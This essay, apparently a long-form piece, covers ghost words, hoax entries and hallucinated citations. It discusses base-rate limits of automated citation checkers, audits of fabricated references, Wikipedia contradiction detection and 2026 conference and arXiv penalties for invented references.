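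The labeled test was easy, as Gracia acknowledges, because the label more or less gave away the answer. He also co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools, and another AI model, Claude, judged almost all the cases. But the difference between 53 percent and 99 percent is too large for those problems to explain. It suggests that putting a corrected text next to the old one does little unless the two are labeled to show which is which.

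A correction in the prompt applies only to that prompt, so the next user who asks without it gets whatever the model learned in training. Search can add the correction automatically, as probably happened when chatbots began to call bixonimania a hoax. This method leaves accurate text about the error intact and depends on that text being available.

### When a mistake becomes a word

Some errors never need removing because people have started to use them. The Irish scholar Tadhg Ua Neachtain misread *cighim*, an old spelling of the verb "I see", as *cigim* in Edward Lhuyd's *Archaeologia Britannica*. From this he formed *cigire*, now the ordinary Irish word for an inspector. The Estonian verb *tuvastama*, to ascertain or identify, comes from a misprint of *turvastama*, which is related to a word for "secure". Later readers produced *Sarum* by wrongly expanding a medieval abbreviation of an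 early form of "Salisbury".

It seems right to count an error as a word once people use it to communicate successfully, without relying on the work that contained it. A parent at an Irish-speaking school who hears that the *cigire* is coming on Tuesday knows what to expect without a dictionary. This change has no exact date, so an editor has to judge it from the evidence of use.

Repeated use alone does not give a ghost character a meaning of its own. People sometimes type 袮 in *negi*, the title of a Shinto priest, but they mean 祢 and would correct the mistake if they noticed it. The character 彁 is a stranger case. It is the title of a song in a Japanese music game, and the point of the title seems to be that nobody knows how to read it.

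The rule works for words because speakers decide what a word means, but they don't decide whether a disease exists. If every eye doctor began to write *bixonimania* in patients' notes, the condition it describes, eyelids turned pink by blue light, would still not exist. The name has become usable in English because people now use it to refer to the hoax.

Anyone who cites a paper is claiming that particular people published a particular text in a particular year, and later citations can't make that true. Someone could write a paper today under an invented title, but it would not be the paper earlier authors said they relied on.

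One of Mair's readers argued that Wikipedia should keep its article on the hsigo, because the creature now belonged to internet folklore and mythical animals do not exist anyway. That is a fair argument for an entry on a modern legend, but it does not support the article's claim that the hsigo comes from Chinese mythology.

### Deleting an entry or labeling it

Deleting a false entry is enough if nobody has copied it. If there are copies elsewhere, deletion removes the one page where the editor could have warned readers. If Wikipedia had simply deleted its article on the *hsigo*, someone searching for the term would have found only pages that described the monkey as genuine. Wikipedia's article on the *xiao* now explains that *hsigo* is a misspelling of *hsiao*, an older spelling of *xiao*, so the same search can lead to the correction.

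The ghost characters allow a rough comparison between leaving errors unmarked and labeling them, since the characters could never be deleted. For nearly twenty years the standard did not mark which characters were doubtful. Dictionary publishers wanted to include every character in it, and some invented pronunciations for the ones they could not trace. Sasahara complained about these "ghost" readings and asked that the facts be made widely known and that future compilers record where each character came from and why they chose it. The 1997 revision included his and his colleagues' findings in an appendix, and dictionaries generally adopted them. Other things also changed in those years, but a compiler who wants to leave out a false reading needs some published reason to do so.

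A good label should identify the error and the correct alternative. The Unicode character U+332C was meant to show *bātsu*, the Japanese word for the Thai baht, in a single square, but its name and sample shape spell *pātsu*, "parts". The standard's notes now describe the character as mistaken and unused, and refer readers to the ordinary baht sign.

A reader in a hurry may miss a label, and a copyist or a program may copy the entry without it, as seems to happen when retracted papers enter training collections without their notices. A warning is easier to lose when it is on a separate page. Gracia suggests storing it in the document's own record, so that anyone who builds a dataset can drop, replace or flag the text.

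A label can also give a false term more publicity than it deserves. Wikipedia's patrollers delete most hoaxes within a day or so, and a permanent warning about each would introduce readers to thousands of inventions they would otherwise never have seen. Before deleting an entry, an editor can search for the term outside the work. If nothing turns up, deletion is probably best. If other books, websites or papers already use the term, the next compiler will need a label showing that someone has checked it.

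## Whether the checks can keep up with machine-made text

James Murray had to trace *abacot* back through more than two centuries of books to find the mistake. Topaz and colleagues' program checked 97.1 million references for one letter published in *The Lancet*. Programs can now do some of an editor's checks about as fast as language models produce text. For other checks, they mostly produce lists of suspected errors that someone still has to read.

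### Lookups and reading

A program can look up a DOI in its register, calculate an ISBN's check digit or search several catalogues for a title. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three databases for tens of thousands of citations, with a median response time of 1.2 seconds per citation. At that rate, checking forty references would take less than a minute.

Other checks require someone to interpret a passage, for example to decide whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a writer used a word or only discussed it. A language model can attempt this, but its judgment may be wrong, whereas checking that a DOI is registered requires no judgment.

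| Question | Older practice | Automated version | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this book number or DOI exist? | ShelfSkewed's work on invalid ISBNs | Lookup in a register | A real number attached to an invented title |
| Does a work with this title exist? | Searching library catalogues | Search of several databases | A real title with invented authors |
| Is something missing from the entry? | The discovery of *dord* | A list of entries without an origin or a source | An invented origin or an irrelevant source |
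| Do two entries conflict? | A reader's note on the Bicholim conflict's dates | A language model compares passages | An invention that nothing else mentions |
| Does the source say this? | Murray's reading of the chronicles | A language model compares the claim with the source | A claim whose source the program can't obtain |
| Has anyone used this word? | Collecting quotations on slips | Search of digitized texts | Copies that look like independent uses |

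### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good lookup tool raises many false alarms when invented references are rare. Suppose 0.3 percent of references are invented, close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, and a tool catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine references. Among 100,000 references, it flags 285 of the 300 invented ones and 997 of the 99,700 genuine ones, so only 22 percent of its flags are right. Kumar and colleagues' hoax classifier would have the same problem on Wikipedia.

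If p is the share of references that are invented, d the share of those that the tool catches and f the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Catching every invented reference would raise the share of flagged references that are actually invented from 22 percent to only 23 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 74 percent, so a developer who wants a useful tool should work on false positives first.

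A tool's false-positive rate matters to authors too. If a paper has forty genuine references, a 1 percent rate gives a one-in-three chance that the tool will flag at least one. At 0.1 percent, the chance is about 4 percent.

### An audit that measured its own mistakes

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data and, in a corrected version published that November, reported 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the earlier figure and explained how it had arisen.

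The first program had read the citations from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often loses spaces, and when the space after a DOI disappeared, the program took the next few words as part of the DOI. No register contained the resulting string, so the program counted it as a hallucinated identifier. It also treated pieces of tables and captions as references, and it recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the source files used to write the papers.

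None of the 939 citations flagged as phantoms in the first audit was fabricated. İlter matched 731 of them to entries in the authors' lists, and an automated check confirmed that 652 of those entries were the works cited. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers from which the first program had recovered nothing.

The second audit had its own base-rate problem. Its automated pass flagged 49 references that matched no record or whose identifier led to a different work. Only five were fabrications, although the pass had wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of the genuine references. It had classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. To find all 13, İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references with help from Claude, an AI model, or about 25 for every fabrication. No second person checked the verdicts.

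Nine of the fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One has the correct arXiv number of a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but has invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Someone who looked up only the number would find a real paper.

İlter's rate of 0.14 percent is much lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 percent for arXiv as a whole. The two may not conflict, because 11 of the 13 fabricated references İlter found came from two papers. İlter gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent, but the formula treats each reference as independent. Because the fabrications were so clustered, another fifty papers could easily give a rate outside that range.

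### How the available tools perform

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were genuine and 33 had problems, ranging from works that nobody could trace to wrong authors, venues or DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
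|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

For most of the tools, about half the flags were right, but almost a third of the references in this test were faulty. If the tools made errors at the same rates where only 0.3 percent of references were faulty, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. That estimate is probably too low, since the references came from only three documents and some false alarms came from misread PDFs. HalRef, which did worst, is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences.

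*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a larger test with similar results, compared a simple DOI lookup with twelve language models that judged references from memory. The lookup wrongly flagged 4 percent of genuine references, the lowest rate, but caught only 22 percent of the false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many but wrongly flagged 70 percent, so it hardly distinguished false references from genuine ones. If 2 percent of references were false, about 16 percent of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the models, would be correct. If 0.3 percent were false, about 3 percent of its flags would be correct. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

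Letting the models search databases made some of them less useful. With access to three databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97 percent of the false references, up from 84 percent, but its false-positive rate rose from 41 to 48 percent. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to flag a reference if even one database lacked it, although each database lacks many real papers. They recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details conflict, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

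Kim and colleagues got their best results when their own program, bibtex-updater, settled the clear cases and passed the rest to a language model. Together they caught 99 percent of the false references and wrongly flagged just under 4 percent of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on performance because they developed the program alongside the test. Even with these results, if 0.3 percent of references were false, only about 7 percent of the flags would be right.

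A tool can have a much lower false-positive rate if it flags only the clearest cases. Topaz and colleagues flagged so few references that their false-positive rate can't have been above about 0.004 percent, though they probably missed many fabricated references. Flagging so little is reasonable for an audit that names papers publicly, but less so for an author cleaning up a draft.

Tools also differ in how much they rely on authors' names. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker caught 94 of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and that the author field was decisive. İlter's comparison of authors flagged only two of nine chimeric references. The comparison works only if the title search has already found the real paper, which an altered title can prevent.

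### Whether models are independent witnesses

Asking several models the same question seems to be an easy alternative to databases for checking references. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing, then searched for each title they gave. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for titles given by two models and 95.6 percent for those given by three or more.

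As with dictionaries, the value of this agreement depends on whether the models are independent. If the ten models were equally reliable and independent, each additional model that agreed would multiply the odds that a title was real by roughly the same amount. In Naser's results, agreement from a second model multiplied the odds by about 35, a third multiplied them by 1.6, and a fourth barely changed them.

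Shared errors or gaps in the databases could explain why the gain levels off. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the citations classed as hallucinated, eight turned out to be real. If some real works never match, the match rate can't reach 100 percent however many models agree.

Repeating the question to a single model worked almost as well. Titles that a model gave in only one of three attempts were real 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for titles it gave at least twice. One model's answers can't independently confirm each other, but repetition seems to show whether the model is inventing a title. An invented title tends to change from one attempt to the next, while a title that appeared often in the training text comes back.

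Agreement between models therefore helps rule out titles that a model makes up on the spot, but does little to rule out errors that were already in the text. In 2024 chatbots from three companies described bixonimania, and all three could have drawn on the same planted pages. Counting them as three independent sources would repeat the mistake of the reader who trusted *phantomnation* because it appeared in three dictionaries. Models from one company are likely to be even less independent. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both named 54 percent of the titles that either one named, compared with 15 to 25 percent for most pairs of models.

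The method also puts obscure books at a disadvantage. The real works in the models' output had typically been cited hundreds of times, compared with the usual 50 to 100 in those fields. A genuine report that few people have read might come up once or not at all, and a journal that relied on agreement among models would flag it. Naser tested mostly small models without web search, so obscure works may come up more often with larger ones.

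### Programs that check Wikipedia

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested CLAIRE, the system that searches Wikipedia for contradictions, on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, about half, as real contradictions. That share is much higher than the citation tools would achieve on ordinary papers, partly because contradictions are about ten times as common on Wikipedia as invented references are in the base-rate example.

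Eight experienced editors also tried CLAIRE. Each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with its help and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they already knew contained several contradictions, so editors would find fewer in ordinary articles.

Checking the whole encyclopedia this way would still take a very long time. The study's figures imply that English Wikipedia contains roughly 2.4 billion separate facts. If CLAIRE flagged 6 percent of them, as it did in the sample, editors would have about 150 million flags to review, which would take 2.5 million hours at one minute each. Editors could start with the flags that CLAIRE scores as most certain, or check only new articles, but they would have to leave most of the backlog unchecked.

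Few of these contradictions involve fabricated terms. Of 331 that Semnani and colleagues analyzed, 55 percent concerned numbers, often dates that were off by one, and 6 percent concerned the identity of a person, place or organization. CLAIRE also raised false alarms over translated names, such as a Japanese album listed under both its Japanese and its English title. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a similar system could probably do better now.

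Other programs look for sentences that need a source and don't have one. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes one that covers the ten language editions with the most active users and uses small models because they are faster. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026), Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues tested the same task in 18 languages. They found that small models trained for the task did better than large general ones, even when the small models were trained only on English examples. This is useful for language editions with few volunteers and little money.

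Like the check that caught *dord*, these programs look for missing information. They would have missed most of the problems in the AI-written articles that Wiki Education examined, where the footnotes were present but didn't support the text.

A program has to open the source to catch that. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that downloads the papers a manuscript cites, finds the passages closest to each claim and has a language model judge whether they support it. It then checks the reference lists of the cited papers. A tool like this could have helped Greenberg with the papers on muscle disease. But the tool gets its papers from open-access collections, so it can't check a claim against a printed book or an article behind a paywall.

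### Penalties for invented references

An outside analysis found at least one hallucinated reference in each of 53 accepted NeurIPS papers from 2025. The organizers had no settled response, and the conference's board said it was monitoring developments. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, raises the questions of whether such papers should be retracted or corrected and what one false reference shows about the rest of a paper. Within a few months, other organizers had adopted specific penalties.

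| Organizer | Penalty in 2026 | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, an AI conference | Rejection without further review | Automated flag, then checks by at least three people; authors can appeal |
| ACL, a language-processing conference | Rejection, even after acceptance | Automated flag, then confirmation by the organizers |
| EMNLP, a language-processing conference | Possible rejection; all authors may be barred for 2026 and 2027 | Automated flag, then checks by senior committee members |
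| arXiv | One-year ban; later papers must first pass peer review elsewhere | "Incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output |

ICLR (2026) explains that its organizers wanted so many people involved because the program had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a reference if the authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR received 19,525 submissions. If each had forty genuine references, a tool with a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 6,500 of the papers.

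ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after a final check found that they cited non-existent works. Their authors had to resubmit through the normal process. The threat of rejection had not stopped authors from submitting such papers, and reviewers had caught only some of them earlier.

EMNLP's rule, as described by GPTZero, the company that supplies its detector, applies to "any unverifiable reference". Unless the committee searches for each flagged work by hand, this standard could punish more honest authors than careless ones. In the 50 papers that İlter studied, 19 cited works were real but missing from the databases that the program searched, while 13 were fabricated. The rule's one clear advantage is that it can bar every author of a paper, which gives co-authors a reason to read the reference list.

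Organizers also have to decide what counts as a hallucinated reference. A citation of a real paper with the wrong conference may come from a language model or from an ordinary slip. Kim and colleagues found that their top-ranked tool changed depending on how they counted such cases. In computing education, Denny and colleagues found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or valid variants, and they confirmed only 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

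arXiv asks for stronger evidence. According to CERN Courier (2026), examples include hallucinated references and leftover instructions from a model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. A severe penalty does little to deter authors who think that nobody will check.

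No good evidence yet shows that any of these penalties has reduced invented references. Submissions to arXiv kept rising after it announced the ban in May. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports about 30,000 a month from March to July and 40,000 in September. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, and co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

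The number of papers does not show how many have invented references. To measure the effect of the ban, someone would have to repeat Zhao and colleagues' count for the months before and after May 2026. A fall would still be hard to interpret, because authors also change models, and a newer model may invent fewer or more references than the one it replaces. In Naser's tests, the share of invented references fell from 45.3 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8 to 56.8 percent between two versions of Anthropic's Haiku.

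Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit on submissions ties the pace of published science to the time that volunteer moderators can spare. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, acknowledged to *Nature* that the limit had delayed good papers, and 澎湃新闻 reports a backlog of almost 4,000 papers.

### Whether checking scales better than fabrication

The best argument that checking can keep up is that authors can do most of it themselves. arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. If each paper has forty references, the tool in the base-rate example would produce about 500 flags a day, and at five minutes per flag the moderators would need 43 hours to review them. If each author ran the tool before submitting, they would have half a flag to check on average, which would take less than three minutes. The author should also already know where the reference came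 from, while a moderator has to work it out.

Such checks cost authors almost nothing. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, a web application that checks up to 500 citations a day for free, enough for a dozen papers. An author who faces a one-year ban has a strong reason to use it, so penalties and cheap tools should work better together than either alone.

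One good objection to this is that a dishonest author can use the same free tool to revise an invented reference until it passes. The remaining fabrications would then mostly be chimeric references, or papers like those on Zenodo, which have genuine DOIs. Another is that long reference lists have lost some of their value as evidence of scholarship. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, an essay from August 2026, argues that they used to show that an author had studied the literature, because compiling one took so much work. A model can now produce a list in seconds, and a checker can remove the false titles without anyone reading the real ones.

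As checks reduce the number of invented references, further checking becomes less efficient. If the share of invented references falls from 0.3 to 0.03 percent, only 22 percent of the references flagged by a tool with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate will actually be invented. Organizers might then reasonably decide that the remaining inventions aren't worth finding.

The case for checking references still seems stronger, provided that a person reviews any flagged reference before anyone is punished. Most invented references appear to come from carelessness rather than fraud, and a careless author has no reason to disguise them, so a lookup will catch many.

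The outlook is worse for claims that someone has to check by reading. Wiki Education needed about half its staff for a month to compare 178 articles with their sources, and a model could write that many in an afternoon. According to 澎湃新闻, Thomas Dietterich, who heads arXiv's computer science section, says arXiv's tests of moderation by language models are still far from practical use. Better models will probably reduce the work, but as long as people have to confirm the models' judgments, the number of available readers will limit how much gets checked.

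Words may be the hardest case, because machine-made text can supply the evidence an editor looks for. Wiktionary requires three independent uses spanning at least a year. A program can find three uses of almost any string of letters in seconds, but it can't easily tell whether three people chose the word or three websites used the same model. Searching only texts from before ChatGPT's release avoids most of this problem for an old word such as *carcelage*, but it can't help with words that people began using last year. For those, an editor may have to find some of the people who used them and ask what they meant.
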